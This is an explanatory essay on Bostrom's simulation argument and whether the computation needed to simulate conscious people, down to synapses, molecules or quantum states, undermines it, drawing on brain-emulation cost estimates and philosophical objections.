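# The simulation argument and the cost of simulating a person down to the quantum level

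## The simulation argument and the objection from quantum detail

The simulation argument concerns whether the world we experience could be a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilization. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote a first version in 2001 and published it in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003 as *Are you living in a computer simulation?* Bostrom (2003) argued that at least one of three claims must be true: almost no civilizations like ours survive to technological maturity, almost no mature civilizations run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation. The claim that we live in a simulation is called the simulation hypothesis. Bostrom did not say which of the three claims is true, and one can accept the argument while thinking the hypothesis false.

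A common objection is that simulators would not have enough computing power. People are made of atoms, which obey quantum mechanics, and each particle added to an exact quantum calculation multiplies the work. A human brain has something like 10^26 atoms (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). If simulating a conscious person requires calculating a brain at that level of detail, no civilization could simulate even one, let alone the vast numbers that Bostrom has in mind. The objection is based on real physics, but whether it affects the argument depends on how much computation Bostrom assumed a simulated person would require, which popular versions tend to leave out.

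### Ancestor-simulations and substrate independence

The simulators in the argument belong to what Bostrom calls a posthuman civilization, one that has most of the technology that physical law and available resources permit. He sets no date for this, and the argument still works if humanity needs several hundred thousand years. Such a civilization might use some of its computers to run ancestor-simulations, each covering the whole mental history of a people like humankind. The simulated people are conscious, unlike video game characters, which only have to look right from outside.

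A program can have experiences only if philosophers are right about substrate independence, the assumption that a mind can run on any material that carries out the right computation, including silicon. Bostrom assumes only the limited version his argument needs. He assumes that a computer would produce experience if it copied the structure of a brain's computational processes in fine enough detail, "such as on the level of individual synapses". He does not assume that whatever behaves like a human is conscious. Synapses are the junctions through which one nerve cell signals to another. Smaller things, such as neurotransmitters, also matter to thought, but on Bostrom's view they affect experience only through their effect on the brain's computational activity. If experiences cannot differ without some difference in which synapses discharge, then a simulation does not need more detail than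 the level of synapses.

The quantum objection challenges that "if," because someone can accept that a computer could be conscious and still think that the necessary computation happens at a scale far smaller than a synapse.

Doubts about substrate independence are separate from the objection that simulating a person takes too much computation, because unlimited computing power would fully answer that objection but not these doubts. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, argues that some of the reasons people give for substrate independence, probably the main ones, are not good. David Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, describes the alternative Godfrey-Smith finds attractive, which is that consciousness may depend on actual electrical oscillations in neurons, with ions crossing cell membranes, and that a simulation would only represent these.

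Nobody has proved substrate independence. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a weaker claim, that if consciousness depends on a system's internal causal and computational organization, then an artificial system that physically has that organization is conscious too. The paper also argues that anyone who denies consciousness to a brain simulation has to name the structure that the simulation lacks and explain why consciousness requires it. It lists quantum structure as one candidate, so defenders of the quantum objection must explain why consciousness requires quantum structure.

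### Bostrom's price for a human history

Bostrom estimates the computation needed to simulate a brain in two ways. The first starts from the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of the computation needed to do the job of the part of the retina that sharpens contrast, a well-understood piece of nervous tissue. Scaled up to the whole brain, this gives about 10^14 operations per second, where an operation is one elementary step of a computer. The second uses the number of synapses in the brain and how often they fire, and gives 10^16 to 10^17. Bostrom allows that simulating the internal processes of synapses and of neurons' branching fibres might require even more, but he also expects that some computation could be saved, since the brain probably has a lot of redundancy to compensate for its unreliable parts. The senses add little, because they deliver only about 10^8 bits per second. He therefore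 uses the estimate for the nervous system as the estimate for the whole person.

For all of human history he gives 10^33 to 10^36 operations, with the inputs in a footnote. Multiplying them out gives something else:

- 10^11 people × 50 years each × 3×10^7 seconds per year = 1.5×10^20 seconds of human life
- at 10^14 operations per second: 1.5×10^34 operations
- at 10^17 operations per second: 1.5×10^37 operations

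So the printed range is too low by a factor of fifteen at both ends, which looks like a slip or very loose rounding. The error hardly matters, because the available computing power could be so large. Bostrom borrows an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second using only mechanisms that engineers already understand in principle. At the high end of his printed range, such a machine could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in a millionth of a second, or fifteen millionths with the multiplication corrected. Even at the corrected figure, it could simulate about two trillion such histories in a year.

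At Bostrom's highest estimate of the computation required, one planet-sized computer could produce about two trillion human histories a year. If simulating a brain properly took a million times more computation than that, the same computer could still produce about two million. Extra detail would have to increase the computation more than a trillionfold before the machine failed to finish a single history in a year, and Bostrom expects a mature civilization to build a great many such machines. An objection based on the computation required therefore needs a very large factor, and exponential growth is the most obvious source of one.

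### From a headcount to three alternatives

The core of the argument is a headcount. Suppose that some number of civilizations reach roughly our level, and that on average H people live in each of them before it either matures or fails to. Those are the unsimulated people. Now let f_P be the fraction of civilizations that survive to become posthuman, and let N be the average number of ancestor-simulations that a posthuman civilization runs. Each simulation replays a history, so each contains about H people. Per civilization there are then f_P·N·H simulated people for every H unsimulated ones, and the simulated share of everybody is

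f_sim = f_P·N·H / (f_P·N·H + H)

H appears in every term and cancels. Bostrom then splits N in two, because many posthuman civilizations may have no interest in ancestor-simulations. He writes f_I for the fraction that are interested and N_I for the average number of simulations that an interested civilization runs, so that N = f_I·N_I and

f_sim = f_P·f_I·N_I / (f_P·f_I·N_I + 1)

The simulated share, f_sim, can be high even on pessimistic assumptions. If only one civilization in a hundred survives, only one in a hundred of those is interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations, then f_P·f_I·N_I is 100 and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99 percent. For f_sim to fall below one half, the product has to be below 1. If N_I is in the trillions, that requires an extremely small f_P or f_I. So either f_P is close to zero, f_I is close to zero, or f_sim is close to one.

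The first alternative, a near-zero f_P, means that practically every civilization at our stage fails to mature. This need not happen soon or violently, since a civilization could also stagnate or collapse and linger for ages. *The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom, 2009) restates the second alternative as a strong convergence among mature civilizations, almost all of which lose interest in creating simulated people. The convergence has to be nearly total because a handful of wealthy enthusiasts could create more simulated people than have ever lived unsimulated. A widespread moral objection to creating simulated people who suffer would not be enough without some way to stop the few who disagree.

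The derivation had a gap that went unnoticed for years. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, pointed out that H cancels only if the civilizations that run simulations had about as many people before maturity as the ones that never do. Suppose one civilization dies out after a trillion people have lived in it, while another matures after a billion and runs ten ancestor-simulations. The formula gives a simulated share of 5/6, but there are ten billion simulated people and just over a trillion unsimulated ones, so the actual share is about 1 percent. The simplest repair is to assume that the two kinds of civilization do not differ in population by an astronomical factor, and Bostrom and Kulczycki work it through for a factor of a million. If simulating civilizations typically had 100 billion people before maturity, the others would have to average more than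 10^17 people each, or five million generations of 20 billion, for the repaired argument to fail. A second repair compares only people at our own stage of history, near the beginning of the computer age. The first repair works because N_I is supposed to be far larger than a million, so anything that reduces N_I also weakens that repair.

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the share of people who are simulated to the probability that you are: if you know that x percent of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing about your own experiences indicates which kind they are, then you should be x percent confident that you live in a simulation. He compares this to a stretch of inert DNA that x percent of people carry without any outward sign. Until you take a test, you should think it x percent likely that you carry it, however different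 the carriers' lives may be. In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), Brian Weatherson distinguishes four readings of the principle and argues that none of them supports the conclusion: two are false, one does not entail it, and one entails it only with an extra hypothesis that we have no reason to believe. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement to his book on virtual worlds, Chalmers thinks that a weak version is enough, on which you treat yourself as equally likely to be any of the beings with your experiences unless you have some special reason to favour some of them. The objection from quantum detail does not affect this dispute, because it concerns how many simulated people there are, and the principle takes that number as an input.

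None of this shows that we are simulated, although summaries often say it does. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, describes Bostrom as concluding that simulated beings would vastly outnumber biological ones and that "it is far more likely" that you are simulated. That summary leaves out two of the argument's three alternatives. In 2003 Bostrom suggested spreading one's confidence roughly evenly over all three. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, assigns the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to give a number, adding that many people find it obvious which alternative is true but disagree about which one. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, attributes an earlier estimate of around 20 percent to Bostrom and an estimate of around 25 percent to Chalmers.

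### Quantum states, in outline

An ordinary computer bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, also has two basic states. The standard example is an electron's spin, which can point up or down. But a qubit can also be in a superposition, a combination of both basic states. Describing it takes two numbers, called amplitudes, one for each basic state, which determine the probability of each measurement result. Amplitudes are complex numbers and, unlike ordinary probabilities, can cancel each other out. A superposition therefore differs from a hidden coin that has already landed heads or tails.

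Two qubits have four joint basic states (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), and describing them takes four amplitudes. Three qubits take eight, and each additional qubit doubles the number, so n qubits take 2^n amplitudes. The complete list of amplitudes is the system's quantum state.

The list of numbers doubles with each added qubit because it has to keep track of entanglement. Sometimes the long list splits into a short list for each qubit, and a hundred qubits then need only two hundred numbers. Qubits are entangled when no such split exists, and their joint state contains links that separate descriptions of each qubit can't capture. Particles that interact usually become entangled. A simulator who could safely ignore most of the entanglement would need far fewer numbers.

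Decoherence occurs when a quantum system in a superposition interacts with its surroundings, such as air molecules, light or warm water. Each interaction entangles the system with something else, and the superposition spreads until nobody could recover it by looking at the system alone. From then on, the system behaves as if it were in one state or another, with ordinary probabilities. Decoherence should be fast in a brain, which is warm and wet. It does not make an exact simulation easier, because such a simulation computes the full quantum state without approximation, and the full list of amplitudes does not get shorter. If anything, the list gets longer, since it must now include the surroundings. But decoherence can make a much simpler description accurate, one that uses ordinary probabilities instead of amplitudes, so a simulation that only has to behave correctly may need vastly less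 computation.

### The objection, premise by premise

*Proof we are not living in a simulation*, an unsigned ScienceBlog essay, argues that simulating quantum systems takes far more computation than simulating classical ones. The work grows in proportion to the number of particles in classical physics, but the equations of quantum mechanics describe whole configurations of particles. If those configurations are stored on a grid with a thousand points along each dimension, each extra particle makes the job a billion times bigger. By this estimate, even a small molecule with a few dozen electrons would require a computer larger than the universe. The essay concedes that approximations might be enough for dead matter, but claims that living things have evolved to exploit quantum entanglement, so that no computer smaller or faster than a living system could simulate it.

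Set out as an argument against Bostrom, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A conscious person exists in a simulation only if the simulation computes the quantum states of that person's brain or body.
2. The cost of computing those states grows exponentially with the number of particles.
3. No civilization can pay that cost.
4. So even civilizations that want to run ancestor-simulations run practically none, and N_I is near zero.

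The objection depends most on premise 1, which has the least support. The essay cites the enzyme that copies DNA, the repair of broken chromosomes, and photosynthesis as evidence. Even if all of these depend on quantum mechanics, that does not show that a simulation has to recompute the quantum mechanics each time. All of chemistry depends on quantum mechanics, yet a model of a cell can use measured reaction speeds. The premise also conflates duplicating a particular brain with simulating a humanlike person. Chalmers accepts that a perfect duplicate would plausibly require fundamental physics, but the simulation argument has the much less demanding requirement of humanlike people, each of them a way that some human being might have been.

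Premise 2 is stronger, with two qualifications. In *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2021) accept the scientific consensus that classical computers cannot simulate many quantum phenomena efficiently and often slow down exponentially, a point the physicist Richard Feynman made in 1981. The first qualification, which they note themselves, is that nobody had proved this. The second is that the premise covers only classical computers. A quantum computer stores amplitudes in its own qubits, so it needs no extra memory for the list of amplitudes that is too long for an ordinary machine, and Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard go on to assume that quantum machines could simulate our physics efficiently.

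In 2017 the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin published a result on the limits of a standard classical method for simulating certain quantum systems, which some of the press misreported as proof that we do not live in a simulation. Bostrom replies that the simulators could use quantum computers or fake the results. ScienceBlog's essayist concedes part of this in the comments under the essay, limiting the claim to ordinary digital computers and accepting that a quantum computer the size of the universe could simulate it.

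The objector must then defend premise 3. If the computing resources needed grow exponentially only on classical machines, the objector needs a separate reason to think that no civilization could build a quantum machine big enough for billions of brains. The known limits on computing are also limits in the universe we observe, whereas the computer running a simulation would be in the base-level, unsimulated reality, where the physics may be different. The essayist agrees that in that case "all bets are off".

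### A fourth possibility

Suppose the premises hold anyway. The simulated share would then be tiny even if every civilization survived and wanted to run ancestor-simulations, making f_P and f_I both equal to 1. With N_I at one in a thousand, f_sim would also be about one in a thousand, and all three of Bostrom's alternatives would be false.

Bostrom's step from the formula to the three alternatives depends on the premise that N_I is extremely large. He supports this premise by comparing a computing speed of 10^42 operations per second with the number of operations needed to simulate human history. The quantum objection disputes the second figure, not the algebra. If it succeeds, it adds a fourth possibility, that mature civilizations exist and are willing to simulate conscious people but lack the computing power.

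Chalmers would include the objection about computing power among the alternatives in the simulation argument's conclusion. The *Online Appendices for Reality+* use the term "sim blocker" for anything that would keep simulated people from outnumbering unsimulated people, and "Sims take too much computer power" is one of them, alongside extinction and lack of interest. In Bostrom's notation, Chalmers says, it is a reason why N may be low. He finds it fairly arbitrary that Bostrom counts two sim blockers as alternatives in the conclusion while ruling out others by assumption. He prefers the broader conclusion that either we are simulated, or humanlike simulations are impossible, or they are possible but few humanlike unsimulated beings will create them.

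The objection from quantum detail is clearer as a separate entry than as part of Bostrom's second alternative. There is some case for including it there, since he defines f_I in terms of sufficient resources as well as interest. But he explains a low f_I by changes of desire or by bans that work, and neither describes a civilization that wants simulations but lacks the resources to run them.

Bostrom's estimate of the computing power needed does not include simulating the entire universe down to the quantum level. He calls that "obviously infeasible" barring radically new physics, a point critics sometimes present as a discovery against him. His estimate covers brains simulated "down to the neuronal or sub-neuronal level" and just enough of the surroundings that nobody inside notices anything wrong, with microscopic detail filled in when someone looks. When the astrophysicist Franco Vazza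 argued in 2025 that simulating our universe is nearly impossible on astrophysical grounds, Bostrom answered that critiques of fully comprehensive simulations miss the point. He is right that his argument doesn't require simulating the whole universe in detail, but it does require simulating brains in detail. If a brain does need its quantum states computed, his estimate is too low by a factor of far more than a trillion. A serious version of the objection is therefore about brains or bodies rather than the rest of the universe.

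### Exact states, molecules, and physics beyond algorithms

People who say that a person is "too complex to simulate" may be making any of three demands of a simulation. These demands would require vastly different amounts of computation and very different justifications.

The mildest version holds that synapses are too coarse and that a simulation has to follow the individual molecules in a brain, perhaps every atom. Chemists already do this on a small scale with molecular dynamics, a method that moves each atom in tiny time steps under computed forces. Simulating 10^26 atoms would take an enormous amount of computation, but when each atom interacts mainly with its neighbours, doubling the number of atoms only roughly doubles the work. Premise 2 is therefore false of this version. The computation required is finite, and the simulation is feasible if the very large but also finite computing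 power available is enough to carry it out.

The premises above describe the demand for exact quantum states, the only one of the three demands for which exponential growth matters. This demand is also hard to justify. Its defender has to hold that even very good approximations of the quantum states are not enough, and that decoherence does not make most of the list irrelevant to anything a person thinks or feels.

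The most radical objection is that physics contains processes no algorithm can follow, so no computer of any size could reproduce them. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) argues for this view. It treats a final theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, with a finite set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving consequences. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of that kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues take those statements to correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic states of black holes, and conclude that something non-algorithmic in nature must determine those facts. They argue that the universe cannot be a simulation because a simulation is an algorithm and would leave that part out.

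The argument's weak step is its move from what cannot be proved to what cannot be simulated. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025), a short independent comment on the paper, illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules about their neighbours. No algorithm can decide in general whether a given pattern will ever settle down. Any laptop can still run the game, because computing the next step requires only the rules, not an answer to that question. Undecidability would block a simulation only if getting from one moment to the next in nature required solving an undecidable problem, and there is no evidence of any physical process that does this. Redden's reply seems correct, and if so, Gödel's theorems don't support the conclusion of Faizal and colleagues.

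Bostrom's simulators can fake black holes, so even a sound proof that black holes defy computation would not undermine his argument unless the uncomputable physics was also at work inside neurons. Faizal and colleagues hint at such a link, citing a proposal from the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff that quantum collapse in the brain gives human thinkers access to truths beyond computation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, does not believe it, and thinks that what physicists have learned about quantum gravity points towards a computable universe. He adds that uncomputable physics would not settle the matter anyway, because a larger universe with uncomputable physics of its own could be simulating ours. This keeps the simulation hypothesis possible but does not save Bostrom's argument, which gets its huge N_I from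 ordinary computers built on known principles. Those computers could not run a brain whose physics no algorithm can follow.

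## How much detail a conscious simulated person requires

The first premise of the quantum objection is that a simulation contains a conscious person only if it computes the quantum states of that person's brain or body. Whether this is true depends partly on whether brains make any special use of quantum mechanics. It also depends on the more general questions of what would make a simulation too coarse to contain a conscious person and how fine a level of detail the known workings of the brain require.

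### When a level is fine enough

Bostrom's synapse example suggests that a level of detail is fine enough if any two brains that match at that level must have the same experiences. For example, the synapses in two brains might discharge in exactly the same pattern for an hour while the water molecules move quite differently. If the two people must still have had the same experiences, then water molecules affect experience only through what they do to synapses, and a simulator need not track them. Bostrom offers the synapse only as an example and allows that the right level may be even coarser.

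A simulator also has to work out what happens next, and this can require finer detail than experience does. An emulator of an old games console can track the console's bits and ignore the electrons in its transistors, because the voltages can vary considerably without flipping a bit. Turbulent water is harder to simplify this way, because small eddies keep altering the large ones. In a brain, whether the next signal crosses a synapse depends on how much neurotransmitter the synapse has left, so a simulator may have to track the transmitter even if experience depends only on the neurons' discharges. But it might need only the amount of transmitter at each synapse, rather than the position of every molecule.

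Nobody knows how much detail a working model of a human brain needs. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call this a central unresolved question in their field. They say the details that might matter include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, direct electrical junctions between neurons and the diffusion of signalling molecules.

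### The price of each level

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the project of copying a brain's workings into software. It lists eleven levels of detail and estimates the computation for most of them in floating-point operations. These are single additions or multiplications, and we can treat them here as operations in general. The last column below applies the estimates to the planet-sized computer from Bostrom's argument, which performs 10^42 operations per second, and to a history containing 1.5×10^20 seconds of human life.

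| What the model tracks | Operations per second, one brain | Human histories from one planet-sized computer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional modules | no estimate | – |
| Brain regions and their connections | no estimate | – |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 200 trillion a year |
| Single neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 200 billion a year |
| Voltages and ion channels in small segments of each neuron | 10^22 | 20 million a year |
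| Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 20,000 a year |
| Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10^26 | 2,000 a year |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 200 a year |
| Locations of those complexes in the cell | 10^30 | one every five years |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | one every 50 trillion years |
| Quantum interactions | no estimate | – |

Each estimate multiplies the number of things tracked, the operations needed to update one of them, and the updates per second. For single molecules that is 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^15, or 10^43 operations per second. This is far more than in the row above, mostly because the model updates each thing a billion times as often, though it also tracks ten thousand times as many things. The estimates are rough. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, points out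 that the entry for spiking neurons doesn't match its own inputs, which multiply to 10^19. Zanichelli and colleagues quote the roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30, which leaves out the row for single molecules.

Tracking the states of protein complexes takes ten billion times more computation than Bostrom's highest estimate for a brain, but a single planet-sized computer could still run 200 complete human histories a year at that level of detail. Tracking the complexes' locations would take five such computers to run one history a year. A tenfold error in these estimates would make no difference to the argument. The amount of computation becomes a serious problem for it at the level of single molecules and below, so anyone who objects on these grounds has to explain why simulating a person requires that much detail.

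The people who had thought most about the matter in 2008 did not think a conscious simulated person required quantum-level detail. Carlsmith reports that an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation put the required level somewhere between spiking neurons and the concentrations of small molecules, or 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second. He adds that strong selection effects probably determined who attended. People who believe that simulating a brain requires computing its quantum states would have little reason to go to such a workshop.

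### Matching what a brain can do

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than thirty experts. He asked how much computation would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform, given the right software. He judged performance only by inputs and outputs, and explicitly left out consciousness and personal identity. His figures are therefore estimates for something that performs like a person but may not be one. They are still relevant to premise 1 because the method he trusts most models the brain's own mechanisms.

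That method starts with the signals passing between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith estimates that each receives a spike, a brief electrical pulse from a neuron, 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second. In the simplest model, each arrival takes one operation, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving cell. More detailed models also calculate how the synapse's response rises and fades, whether the cell fires, and how synapses change with learning. Allowing for all this, he estimates a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

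The low average firing rate is plausible because spikes use a lot of energy, even though some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second. Carlsmith cites an estimate that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. In a 1998 estimate, Bostrom assumed an average of about 100 signals per second at each synapse, which is more likely to make his figures for the brain too high than too low.

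Carlsmith leaves out most of what happens inside a cell because it can affect the performance of a task only by changing the signals that the cell sends to others. A model that gets those signals right can summarize the rest. This argument is hard to fault for task performance, but extending it to experience also requires Bostrom's assumption that chemistry matters only through computation.

Three other methods serve mainly as checks:

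- Scaling up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina or parts of the visual cortex. Carlsmith gives this less weight, because it is unclear how well the software matches the tissue or how typical the tissue is of the brain.
- Using the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain's 20 watts would pay for something like 10^22 erasures a second. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not airtight.
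- Comparing how much information the brain moves around with how much computers move. This gives 10^16 to 3×10^17, in an estimate by the research group AI Impacts that Carlsmith had not vetted.

He concludes that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 are needed below 10 percent. He also describes a disagreement among his experts that more data might not settle soon. Some start from simple models that have had some success and want evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full biological complexity of a neuron and want evidence that any of it can safely be left out. With so little known, the estimate depends heavily on the starting point. The quantum objection takes the second approach to its extreme.

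Five years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", again because nobody has established which details matter. They work out two reference cases instead of a single best estimate. The simpler one uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, in which a voltage builds up, slowly drains away and triggers a spike when it crosses a threshold. Simulating such a neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. The other divides each neuron into five segments and models the ion channels in each. A single segment can take from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. The synapses often take more computation than the neurons. By these estimates, simulating a human brain in either case would require a very large computer cluster, but one no larger than the biggest that AI companies had already built.

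Zanichelli and colleagues stress that neither case is an upper bound. Highly detailed models might need hundreds of segments per neuron, and both cases omit glial cells and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons. Both also omit the long-term changes in synapses that underlie learning, so the simulated brain could not form new memories, a drastic omission for someone who is supposed to live through a human history. Still, the table leaves room to add all of these many times over.

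### What simulated brains have reproduced so far

The direct way to find out which details matter is to leave some out and see whether the simulated brain still works. The smallest test case is the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet in 2020 Carlsmith could report no model that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025, worm models with simulated bodies reproduced specific behaviours. The slow progress is a reason not to assume that a wiring diagram is enough. But it doesn't show that a model needs finer detail than synapses, because the map leaves out how strong each connection is and how each cell responds, and a model at the right level of detail can still fail if those values are wrong.

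The fruit fly provides better evidence for coarse models. Researchers have used the adult fly's wiring diagram to model its entire brain without simulating any molecules. These models correctly predict how neurons respond and what particular circuits do in feeding and grooming, so the pattern of connections apparently captures much of what matters for those behaviours.

Two models of the mouse visual cortex show that a correct prediction can reveal little about the level of detail that produced it. In 2020 a team at the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, simulated a column of tissue with about 52,000 biologically detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The team tuned the connections to recordings from living mice, then simulated the response to moving stripes and compared the model's firing rates and direction preferences with those of real neurons.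 Other experiments later confirmed some of the model's predictions about the cortex's wiring. A further study found that the model got the pattern of electrical currents across the tissue wrong, and the researchers had to adjust the connections and add feedback from elsewhere to correct it.

Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2025. They trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in mice watching films, without giving it a wiring diagram. The network predicted how individual neurons would respond to new films, and its artificial versions of those neurons developed the same orientation preferences. Models with and without detailed neurons can both reproduce activity in the visual cortex, so predicting activity is not enough to show that a model works the way the brain does.

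Detailed models have the same problem. The Blue Brain Project simulated a piece of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, dividing each neuron into many segments. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that different neuron and synapse settings can produce similar overall activity, so matching experimental results doesn't confirm that a model has the brain's actual settings.

Human-scale simulations also exist, but they mainly test hardware. Yamazaki and colleagues modelled 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, on Japan's K supercomputer. The model ran 578 times slower than real time and reproduced some features of a reflex that steadies the eyes. Lu and colleagues later simulated a whole brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, on about 14,000 graphics processors at 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Across the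 cortex, the simulated brain-scan signal correlated at 0.75 with that of a real person looking at pictures. However, the scans average over huge numbers of neurons, so a great many different brains would produce the same averages. The researchers also set the connections statistically, from scans with a resolution of three millimetres. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a proper human emulation is probably a few decades away.

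Zanichelli and colleagues use the word "emulation" only for a model that reproduces a brain's internal causes at some chosen level, not for one that reproduces only its outputs. Their example of the second kind is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could write in the diarist's voice, but if a user asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. It would also write that it was conscious if the diarist had written that, so its statement would not be evidence for or against its being conscious.

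If a synapse-level model of a human brain passed every test, including tests in which experimenters silence or stimulate particular neurons, that would be strong evidence that finer detail makes no difference to what a brain does. It would be evidence about experience only for someone who already thinks that experience depends on what the brain computes. One reason to think so is that people talk about their experiences by means of nerve signals to the muscles of the mouth. If some fine detail could change an experience without changing any nerve signal, nobody could ever mention the change. A person's pain could vanish while he went on complaining about it in the same words. This is possible, but anyone who wants to simulate quantum states because they might change experience without changing nerve signals has to accept it.

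### Brains work in the middle of noise

A person's thoughts and feelings stay coherent from one second to the next despite randomness in the brain, which is a better argument against exactness than the success of any model so far. Neurons are warm and wet, and the molecules around them collide constantly. The channels that let ions through a neuron's membrane open and shut partly at random. When a spike arrives, the chance that a given release site releases any neurotransmitter can be below 10 percent at some synapses and above 90 percent at others. If thoughts and feelings depended on the exact position of every molecule, each collision would change them, and nobody could sustain a thought.

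The noise also limits how much precision matters in a neuron's voltage and the strength of its synapses. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the voltage carries 6 to 7 bits of usable information, or about a hundred distinguishable levels, so most of the digits in a voltage calculated to fifteen decimal places would be noise. Another estimate is that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable levels.

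A simulator may still need to include the noise, since brains may use it. But a program can imitate random noise by drawing random numbers with the right probabilities, instead of working out which molecules hit which channel. Carlsmith doubts that this would add much computation, partly because the probabilities at a synapse seem to follow a simple pattern. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist he consulted, thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in more complicated ways. If it does, the simulator needs a better rule for drawing the numbers, but that still requires far less detail than an exact microscopic state.

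Small differences, however, don't always stay small. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, and circuits of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially. One ion channel opening a moment early may therefore determine whether a neuron fires, and that neuron may eventually affect which of two jobs a person chooses. A simulation that replaces real collisions with random numbers will eventually diverge from the brain it imitates.

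A simulated brain would diverge from the original, and extra precision would delay this only briefly. Suppose, for illustration, that an error doubles every tenth of a second. An error of one part in 10^15 then grows to full size in about five seconds, and making the starting error a billion times smaller adds only about three more. Even an atom-for-atom duplicate of the brain would soon diverge, because different air molecules would strike it and different random events would occur inside it. Exact agreement with the original is therefore an unreasonable test of whether the simulation contains a person, since a living duplicate would fail it too.

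### A particular person, or a person of the same kind

The reply from chaos does apply when the goal is to predict what a particular individual will do. Working out whether Napoleon would still have invaded Russia after a different breakfast might take more detail about him and everything around him than anyone could obtain. Uploading, the idea of moving a living person's mind into a computer, requires less detail. The upload has to keep the person's memories and character, but it may then go its own way, as the person would have done after a different night's sleep. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a standard for uploads, which Zanichelli and colleagues take up, that an emulation should deviate from the original brain by less than that brain varies from one trial to the next.

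The simulation argument requires only humanlike people, not duplicates of anyone who ever lived. If a random number in the simulation leads a simulated woman to attend a different university from her real counterpart, she is still one conscious person and counts once in Bostrom's formula, just as she would if the simulation had reproduced history exactly.

Bostrom's argument doesn't require an ancestor-simulation to replay real events, although the name suggests a replay. It requires simulated histories with about as many people as the real one and the same general kind of life, even if particular events, such as Napoleon's campaigns, never happen in them. The objection from chaos would apply fully to simulators who wanted a faithful replay, and they would also lack scans of nearly everyone who has ever died.

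The distinction also removes several practical obstacles that make brain emulation look hopeless today. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging one human brain at the level of synapses within a decade would take around 30,000 electron microscopes, and that storing the images would take at least two zettabytes, about two billion one-terabyte disks. Those requirements apply to copying a particular brain. A civilization that understood human biology well enough could, in principle, start with a generic human brain, or let simulated brains develop from infancy, without scanning each inhabitant. Present-day neuroscience is far from that understanding, but what is missing is knowledge rather than computing power, and Bostrom's argument does not require a civilization to acquire it by any particular date.

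### When no amount of detail is enough

Some philosophers and scientists would reject every row of the table, because they think a program on an ordinary computer could not be conscious, however detailed it was. The best-known argument for this comes from the American philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he imagined a man who speaks no Chinese, alone in a room, producing correct Chinese answers by following a rulebook. Searle claimed that the man understands none of the Chinese, and that a computer running a program doesn't understand what it processes either.

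Searle also considered the reply that the program might simulate a real Chinese speaker's brain, synapse by synapse. He changed the example so that the man opens and closes valves in a huge system of water pipes, with each connection standing for a synapse in the speaker's brain. The system gives the right answers, but according to Searle neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He holds that the simulation copies the formal pattern of firing but lacks the brain's power to cause mental states, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Critics answer that the understanding would belong to the whole system, so the man's ignorance proves nothing. They add that a simulated calculator really adds, so a simulation can sometimes do what the original does. The dispute is over whether a mind is more like rain or addition in this respect, and simulating molecules instead of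 synapses would not help to decide it.

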